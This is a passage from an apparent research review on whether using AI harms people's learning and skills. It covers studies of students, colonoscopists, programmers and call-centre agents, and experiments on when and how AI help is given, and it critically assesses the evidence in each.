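Pupils' marks may also have fallen because of something else that happened just as they started using AI. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving to work elsewhere, which could both lower a child's marks and lead the child to ask a chatbot for help. Strömberg and colleagues looked for equally large falls among pupils who weren't using AI and found only five who had lost more than 20% over six months. Such falls were rare even in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils didn't yet use AI. Demombynes accepts that other shocks can't explain the whole result, but thinks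 the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the paper reports.

Together, these checks make it likely that heavy use of AI for homework substantially harmed these pupils' exam results. They are less helpful for deciding whether the loss was 20% or 10%.

### Evidence from other student records

Ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, suggest that students in the United States also changed how they worked. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to work on an interactive graph. If students were simply becoming faster at mathematics, they should have spent less time on both.

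In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, and hardly changed in grade 5. On a college placement test, students also became faster at word problems only when the test was unsupervised, which strongly suggests that they were using AI.

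Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests to see whether students had learned less. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60% right, they would now get about 53%. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, probably because students could use AI during the test.

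These records don't follow individual students or show who used AI. The practice and test data also came from different groups of students, so Rismanchian and colleagues can't show that the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Students under supervision still spent as long on word problems, relative to graph problems, as they had before ChatGPT. This doesn't establish that they remained as persistent, because if AI had made them less patient in general, they would have spent less time on both kinds of problem and the comparison would have missed it.

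*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) tracks individual students using grades from a leading Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. It compares the second-year grades of students who could use AI in homework-heavy first-year courses with those of students who had started before ChatGPT. The students who could use AI scored about 0.9 points higher out of 100 in second-year courses where AI could again help, but about 0.5 points lower in those that relied on laboratory work and in-class exams.

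The second difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.2. Hausman and colleagues nonetheless conclude that AI undermines the skills students need when they work without it. A simpler comparison that ignored differences between courses gave a loss of 9.2 points, so nearly all of that gap came from which courses students took.

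Even the largest loss in the confidence interval is far smaller than the one in China. One reason may be that Hausman and colleagues measured whether students had the opportunity to use AI, not how much they used it. Lecturers may also adjust grades to keep the average steady, which would hide a decline that affected most of the class. The university students may also have been better at using AI while still doing the work they needed to learn from.

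### Brain recordings and "cognitive debt"

Many people know about the possible long-term effects of AI from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Over four months, the researchers used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. In the first three sessions, 18 people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without it and those from the unaided group wrote with it.

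Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. These differences had not completely disappeared in the last session, when the group wrote without ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now weakens people's thinking later.

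The last session matters most for a claim about carry-over effects, but it is the weakest part of the study. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that people wrote on familiar topics in the last session, so practice may have affected the results. To rule this out, Kosmyna and colleagues would have needed a group that wrote about a familiar topic again with the same tool.

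The brain recordings are hard to interpret for other reasons. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining clearly how they had chosen them or allowed for chance findings. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had a larger number of significant connections than the unaided group. Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker connectivity could reflect a change in attention, strategy or motivation rather than less thinking.

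The results about memory and ownership are easier to understand, but they don't clearly show harm either. People who used a search engine could quote from their essays about as well as people who used no tool, so memory didn't steadily worsen as people relied more on tools. Kosmyna and colleagues also contradict themselves about which group quoted more accurately in the last session. If ChatGPT wrote much of an essay, a person who feels little ownership of it is judging their own contribution correctly, which would be a sign of good metacognition.

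Later writers have used the phrase "cognitive debt" for quite different things. The phrase builds on a metaphor Cunningham introduced in 1992 for programmers who release unfinished code quickly and have to deal with the problems later. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Storey uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software. Choudhuri and colleagues use it for a cycle of growing reliance on AI. Kosmyna and colleagues' study can't establish either effect, because it covered only four essay sessions, which are a poor guide to daily use, and didn't involve software teams.

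### Six months of confidence and checking

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Each time, they asked participants whether they could solve problems on their own and check whether an answer was correct. They also gave them four mathematics problems, ranging from finding 20% of 150 to working out the most profitable plan under several constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT for any of the problems.

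Over the six months, the share of people who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The table shows how their confidence and accuracy changed.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Could check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Could solve complex problems alone | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Could check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |
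| Actual accuracy on the four problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |

People seem to have lost confidence in their ability to solve and check difficult problems, while their accuracy hardly changed. But the fall in confidence may partly reflect changes in who answered. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people left and at least 15 joined after the first survey, and students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the third. Hümmer and colleagues report percentages for each group as a whole and don't track the individuals who stayed.

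The drop from 90% to 73% could also be due to chance. In the first survey, 18 of 20 people said they could solve difficult problems alone, compared with 16 of 22 in the third. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests because they intended the study as a pilot, and they had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

In the third survey, people got the easiest problem right 95% of the time and the hardest 48% of the time. In the first survey, those figures were 100% and 50%. Their abstract describes the third survey's gap as a decline in accuracy, which is easy to misread as a decline over time.

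Hümmer and colleagues also report growing overconfidence about the hardest problem. In the first survey, 64% thought their solution was correct, and 50% of the answers were right. In the third, 94% thought so, but only 48% of the answers were right. The confidence and accuracy figures may describe different people, because the instructions asked people to rate a solution only if they had used ChatGPT, whereas the accuracy figure covers everyone's answers. The comparison may therefore not show a loss of calibration. One table also gives the accuracy in the third survey as 13% instead of 48%, which makes the gap look far larger.

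The share of people in the survey who used AI to check whether work was correct rose from 52% to 70%, but the survey didn't observe how carefully people checked. For some, this could be metacognitive offloading, while others may have started checking work they previously wouldn't have checked.

### Surveys that question the same people repeatedly

Results from larger panel surveys, which question the same people several times, are more hopeful. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through a year of supervised hospital training. Students who participated more in AI-assisted diagnosis at the start scored higher on critical thinking six months later, after allowing for their earlier scores. The link was about 0.23 standard deviations. By contrast, heavier AI users scored lower in Choudhuri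 and colleagues' single survey.

Both results may be right, because experienced doctors supervised the medical students and could show them when to doubt the AI. But no group trained without AI, and keen students may have both used the system more and learned more from everything else in the hospital. Yang and colleagues also think that AI use improved critical thinking partly by teaching students how AI works. Their figures for this are inconsistent, because the two links they report, 0.341 and 0.289, multiply to about 0.10, while they give the indirect effect as 0.142.

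Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning*, surveyed university students in China about whether they used AI to clarify tasks and revise their work, checked its answers, and avoided letting it replace their own work. Students who more often used AI this way later reported better self-regulation, which includes planning, monitoring and persisting with difficult work (the association was 0.35). Those with better self-regulation later reported less procrastination and more engagement with their studies.

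Of the 1,200 students who took the first survey, 788 completed the last. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of student who dropped out and found similar results. A bigger problem is that they measured a careful way of using AI, and careful students probably do many other things carefully too. The study can't show whether these students would have done better or worse without AI.

To try to tell whether AI use affects reflection or the reverse, both teams controlled for earlier scores, which is an improvement on a single survey. Researchers do this in both directions with a cross-lagged model, which tests whether AI use in January predicts reflection in June among students who were equally reflective in January, and whether reflection in January predicts later AI use.

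A model that predicts students' next reflection score from their current score and AI use can still show an effect of AI use where there is none. One questionnaire measures only roughly how reflective someone usually is. If less reflective students tend to use more AI, their AI use provides more information about their usual level of reflection. It will then help predict their next score even if neither their AI use nor their reflection ever changes.

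A better method compares people with their own usual level, for example by testing whether a student who uses AI more than usual in one month reflects less than usual in the next. This can give a different result from comparing students with each other. In *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning*, students who took a more active part in their course at the start reported more metacognitive self-regulation five weeks later. The link disappeared when the researchers compared students with their own usual levels, although three surveys were too few for the method to work well.

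AI use and self-regulation may also influence each other. In *Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence*, music students who practiced more with AI later reported better self-regulation (0.31), and those with better self-regulation later practiced more with AI (0.24). If something similar happens with chatbots, students who already plan and check their work well may learn to use AI productively, while those who don't may hand over more and more of it. Average results would hide this difference.

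### Which abilities researchers have followed

Researchers have followed metacognition for up to about a year, but mainly by asking people about their habits and confidence. They haven't repeatedly tested the same people to see whether their judgements of their unaided work become less accurate as they use AI. The only direct measurements of error detection come from Rani and colleagues' month-long study, in which people were asked to identify fake news. Hümmer and colleagues only asked participants to rate their own checking ability.

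Evidence on persistence and error tolerance is similarly thin. Zhou and colleagues tracked how students dealt with failing programs over a term, but the students got only occasional help from AI. Margulieux and colleagues measured fear of failure at the start and end of a term, and Zhao and colleagues asked about procrastination. Nobody has followed heavy AI users for months to see how they respond to their own mistakes when they have to work alone.

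The Chinese exam results don't fill this gap, since low marks can't show whether pupils gave up too soon or had learned less. They don't show a lasting effect either, because the pupils were still using AI for their schoolwork.

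## What happens to skills at work?

Workers who rely on AI could lose skills they have or fail to develop new ones. The best-known evidence of loss comes from Poland, where experienced doctors began using AI for some patients and then found fewer precancerous growths than before when they worked without it. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no such loss. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar tool, while call-centre agents seem to have learned from the replies that an AI suggested. Almost nobody has measured whether workers question their own judgement less.

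### Experts who may lose a skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 highly experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The table covers about three months before the AI was introduced and three months after.

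| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Among the 1,443 patients examined without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, but they were too rare to compare reliably.

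Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected a computer's help. If they are right, the doctors in Poland may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched for them less thoroughly. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

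### Did the patients change?

The study did not randomly assign centres to a period with or without AI, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at almost the same time, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so they may have hurried. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking.

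The results with AI are another reason to suspect that the patients were different. In a randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about 20%, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Data from a similar centre that never introduced AI could have helped show which.

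The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

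### Later studies of colonoscopy

The Polish study couldn't show a lasting effect because its doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the AI away completely. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

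| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly from start to end. Allowing for chance, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by up to about 5 percentage points or risen by up to about 2. A loss as large as the Polish one so looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

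This is less reassuring than it seems, because the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but by the last phase they had about 17 more months of practice than in the first, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

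Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if doctors do worse while they alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once the AI is gone. A Japanese study casts some doubt on this. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors for three years at a centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. These doctors alternated too, but their detection rates without AI did not decline. Those who started with a rate of 25% or more kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

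*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. (The editorial also describes the Polish loss as greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were veterans.)

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point to a different reason for concern in the Japanese data. Among equal numbers of patients, doctors detected 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients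 probably differed in unmeasured ways. If so, the patients were imperfectly matched, which makes the study's other results less reliable too.

Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but a temporary one remains plausible. Many readers will have heard only about the Polish study. Even *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, bases its discussion of lost skill in colonoscopy on that study and leaves out the other two.

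### Never-skilling

Trainees who have always worked with AI may never learn to find adenomas unaided, which some writers on medical education call "never-skilling". This is harder to detect than an experienced doctor's loss of skill, because trainees have no better past performance to compare with. Trainees may not notice it themselves either, since they have never known what it is like to do the job well alone.

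To detect never-skilling, a hospital would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, and test both groups without AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors don't provide this comparison, because each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and then worked without AI in its first phase. The little evidence on trainees is encouraging. The Japanese researchers' reply cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which trainees who had AI during their initial training did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. Never-skilling is still mostly a prediction in medicine. Some of the clearest evidence about people learning new skills at work comes from programming.

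### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. The researchers randomly gave half of the programmers an AI assistant (GPT-4o) that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

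The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. That is a fairly large effect (d = 0.74). The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

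Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They already knew how to program but were new to Trio. The experiment therefore shows how AI affects what working programmers learn about a new tool, but it can't show what happens to people who learn to program with AI from the start.

The gap was largest on questions that asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Many of these errors involved the same Trio concepts as the quiz. This explanation fits the research on error management training. However, Shen and Tamkin didn't control how many errors people ran into, and they hadn't planned the comparison between question types in advance.

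They also watched recordings of people working with the AI and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
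| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the average for the programmers without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start, and a score based on two people is very weak evidence.

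After the tasks, people who had used AI rated their own learning lower than those who had not. On average, they seem to have noticed that they had learned less, unlike the students in some other experiments who mistook an AI's fluent explanation for their own understanding.

### Were the two groups comparable?

In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues that Shen and Tamkin's experiment can't show whether AI harms learning. Everyone worked in a web page made for coding interviews, which apparently lacked the usual automatic code completion. One group could use the AI to fill that gap, while the other had to remember every bracket and keyword. The blogger therefore thinks the experiment measured the effect of having any coding tools at all, rather than the effect of AI.

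Some evidence suggests that the handicap was real. In a pilot study, only 60% of the people without AI finished in time, partly because they struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment, but 4 of the 26 people without AI still didn't finish, while everyone with AI did. They had also told people to work as fast as they could, which put more pressure on those without AI.

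However, poor tools and stress should have made it harder to learn about Trio, and the people who worked with them still did better on the quiz. The objection is stronger against the finding on speed and against applying the result to ordinary workplaces. A programmer working without AI would have code completion, so they might run into fewer errors and learn less from them than the participants did.

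The same critic objects that the quiz came straight after the tasks. Anthropic accepts that the experiment doesn't settle whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill. The gap could shrink as people use Trio in their jobs, or grow if those who had relied on AI kept doing so.

### Missing the experience of failure

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior software engineers and eight "juniors" in South Korea about how AI is changing the way people become experts. The juniors were students or recent graduates who had not started their careers, so they mostly described university courses.

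All eight juniors said they could now get good results without the struggle they remembered from before AI. One, who had seen only good examples, said, "I don't know what not to do." A senior engineer independently described the same gap, defining seniors as people who know how work should not be done. Another said that AI has made code easy to write, but checking it still takes a lot of effort. On this view, people learn to check work by first getting it wrong themselves.

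One junior took two courses on similar material and got the same grade in both, but felt that the one completed with AI had mainly taught them how to use ChatGPT. Another described presenting AI-generated material during an internship without having had time to check it, while wondering, "Is this even right?" In Nelson and Narens's terms, the second junior's monitoring worked but control did not follow, much as some of the airline pilots noticed a faulty instrument but failed to investigate it.

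Junior engineers can also miss these experiences without using AI. The founder of a start-up told Yu and Moon that the company had let many juniors go and that productivity hadn't suffered, because AI did the simple tasks they used to learn from. A senior at a large company disagreed, saying juniors there still did much the same work. Another described a deliberate way to preserve that work, in which newcomers first take a tiny correction, such as a missing full stop, through every step of releasing a product, then move on to problems they have to define themselves.

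Interviews like these can show how people might lose skills, but not how common it is. Yu and Moon recruited people through their own networks, spoke to each only once and didn't test anyone's skills. The students may also remember their early courses as more instructive partly because everything was new to them then.

### Learning from an AI's examples

The best evidence that AI can teach people at work comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received an AI that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most.

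When the system broke down and agents had to answer customers alone, they kept part of their performance gains, which indicates that they had done more than pass on the AI's suggestions. Agents who had used the AI for longer and followed its suggestions more closely kept the most, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance always weakened skill.

This may have happened because the system had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents. A new agent with an angry customer saw what an expert might write, could use or change it, and soon learned how the customer reacted. Similar problems recurred often, so the agent had many chances to recognise a pattern and reuse it. In this respect, the suggestions resembled the worked examples that help beginners learn in Sweller's research.

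The programmers using Trio had fewer such chances, because they did each task only once and could paste in working code without reading it. Good examples don't always teach a skill in other jobs either. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost that ability when they no longer had the AI. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. A consultant may be able to use a statistical program written by an AI without understanding any of it, whereas an agent has to understand a reply at least well enough to judge whether it suits the customer.

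AI can also teach by giving people feedback on their own attempts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 968 people who practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

Because outages are temporary, the call-centre result can show only that agents retained something for a while. They may have remembered useful phrases and solutions without getting better at solving new problems. Following a suggestion closely is also good practice only if the suggestion is right, and an agent who learned from a wrong one could keep repeating the mistake when the AI was down.

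### What workplaces have and haven't measured

Most workplace studies measure how much people get done with AI, which can't reveal a loss of unaided skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which doctors at every skill level found more adenomas with AI. A study of that size could detect even a small fall in unaided detection if it compared the same doctors' unaided work before and after they had used AI. The smaller studies in Poland, Norway and Japan tracked unaided detection because their doctors did some colonoscopies without AI.

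Even these studies provide little evidence about whether doctors notice their own mistakes. None of the colonoscopy studies recorded whether doctors took a second look when unsure, or how confident they were that they had missed nothing. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to measuring this, because people had to find faults in code, but the low scores may only mean that people knew less about Trio.

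The evidence on self-questioning is mainly workers' own reports, such as knowledge workers saying they put less effort into critical thinking when they trusted AI more. Companies may already have better evidence in their records. Software teams, for example, often keep a history of every code change and who reviewed it. That history could show whether programmers who use AI heavily now find fewer faults in colleagues' code than they used to, or submit more code with mistakes that a second reading would have caught.

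## Does it matter how the AI is used or designed?

If AI does harm mainly by replacing people's own effort, better habits and better-designed assistants could prevent much of it. For example, a student who works on a proof for ten minutes before asking a chatbot for a clue gets some practice that they would miss by asking for the finished proof. Several experiments from 2026 offer some support for this idea. People tended to do better when they did more of the work themselves, and having an AI available didn't always hurt them. But researchers mostly tested people within the same session, so it is unclear whether any of these designs helps in the long term.

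### Working alone before asking for help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 American graduates puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, a randomly chosen group still had no help, while two others could press a button that revealed where one object belonged. Solving a puzzle earned one point, and each press lost participants 0.1 points in one of these groups and 0.18 in the other. Everyone then did a final round alone.

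All the groups got faster with practice. By the final round, people without the button were placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more for people with expensive help and 1.32 more for people with cheap help. These differences could be due to chance, though we would expect this order if easy help gets in the way of learning. The cheap-help group took clearly longer over each final puzzle (112 seconds, compared with 92 for people without the button), but they got about as many objects right and don't seem to have given up sooner.

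Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked before asking for help. They called this "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that came before the first request. In their model, a person's expected gain in skill was:

0.67 − 0.53 × starting skill + 0.125 × solo share

People who started with less skill improved more, and so did people who spent a larger share of the time working alone. Both measures are relative to the average, so someone average on both would gain 0.67. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. When the researchers replaced the share of time spent alone with the number of requests, the coefficient for requests was almost exactly zero.

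This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people who asked an AI for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers. But the evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the solo-share coefficient runs from 0.002 to 0.246. People also chose when to ask, and someone who enjoys puzzles may both wait longer and learn faster. Solo share is also an odd measure of independent thought, because someone who asks for one object after five seconds and then thinks hard about the other five gets a very low score.

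### Feedback on one's own AI use

In their experiment on fractions, Maier and colleagues tried to change how people used an AI without restricting it. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone asked for it. Everyone did ten practice problems, saw the correct answer after each one, and then took a six-question test alone.

After each practice problem, one group read a short AI-written note that described how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. Another group earned points for effort, with a correct answer worth 10 points if they had used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group received both.

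| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. With feedback, the odds of asking for a full answer were 0.47 times as high, which would cut a 50% chance to 32%. The odds of getting a test question right were 1.51 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. The averages in the table differ by less because the ratios describe a change for one person,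 and some people almost always or almost never asked for answers, whatever their group.

Both effects are uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals, 0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33, reach 1, which would mean no effect. Maier and colleagues called the results significant because they had predicted the direction in advance and tested only for that direction.

Points for effort had no significant effect on either outcome. People who could earn them used the assistant on fewer problems, even though asking for guidance didn't reduce their points. When they used it, they asked for the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people who got only feedback. A penalty may discourage people from using the assistant in general without teaching them to ask better questions.

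Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for one full answer after another. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, and people with feedback 56%. But feedback didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their test scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Comparing the AI-only group with the no-AI group is the most direct test of whether AI help is harmful in itself. The AI-only group scored 3 percentage points lower on the test, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.42 to 1.51). Substantial harm is still possible, since an odds ratio of 0.42 would cut a 50% chance of a right answer to 30%.

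Liu and colleagues found clearer harm than Maier and colleagues did on similar problems, perhaps because 61% of Liu's AI users said they had mainly used it to get answers, while fewer than 40% of Maier's AI-only group ever asked for an answer. The tests also differed, since Maier's used new numbers for every question, whereas one of Liu's test problems had already appeared in practice.

Across all the AI groups, people who asked for full answers more often did worse on the test. But people who felt less confident about fractions also asked for answers more often, and there was no pretest of their initial skill.

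### Early or late access

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when people could use a chatbot. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They read seven documents, some of them untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the chatbot (GPT-4o) during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

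Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for mistakes. Afterwards, people summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
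| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

Having the chatbot from the start helped people who were in a hurry, but people who had 30 minutes tended to write better essays if they started without it. This reversal is statistically strong overall, although no difference between any two groups' 30-minute essay scores is significant by itself.

The first and third rows are comparable because, with 30 minutes, both groups had the chatbot for ten minutes and worked alone for 20. With 30 minutes instead of 10, the late group came up with about 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, but the early group came up with only 0.3 more. People who saw the chatbot's arguments first may have stopped looking for others.

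Constant access may also have made people less careful about sources. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for those who never had it. Yet all the groups rated their own critical thinking about equally. Late access had one advantage over no access: it made people's essays less one-sided. Some who had argued only against the offer added arguments for it after consulting the chatbot.

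Rotter and colleagues used a system that controlled when each student could use AI. They had trained it on simulated students, rewarding it for allowing access after a struggle and penalising it for allowing access too soon. On the later test, students whose access the system controlled averaged 5.1 out of 8, compared with 4.0 for those with unlimited access and 5.3 for those who never had AI.

The timed group also used AI much less, with an average of 2.5 requests compared with 11, and 43% of the group never used it. They may have done better than the unlimited group because they used less AI, not because they got it at the right moment. Rotter and colleagues also assigned each of the nine sessions to a single condition and strongly encouraged students to use AI whenever they had it.

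Zhi and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which AI explanations helped most when students had tried the problem first. But the German students in Fischer and colleagues' trial learned less when they had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot. A delay may help only when students have something to attempt while they wait.

### Tutors that adjust their help

A tutor can give more help when a learner is stuck and less when the learner makes progress, instead of using a fixed delay. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a tutor for short Python exercises. One exercise was a bus-fare calculator, for which the learner had to decide details such as whether to apply a surcharge before or after a discount.

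The tutor first names the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer. If that doesn't help, it adds a specific hint, then works through a similar but smaller problem. If the learner is still stuck, it makes that one decision for them and moves on. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind.

The 131 adults in the analysis each did one exercise with this tutor, one with a tutor that answered any request, and one with a tutor that only asked questions unless the learner gave up or had been stuck for a long time.

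| | Answered requests | Only asked questions | Adjusted its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to do the work | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

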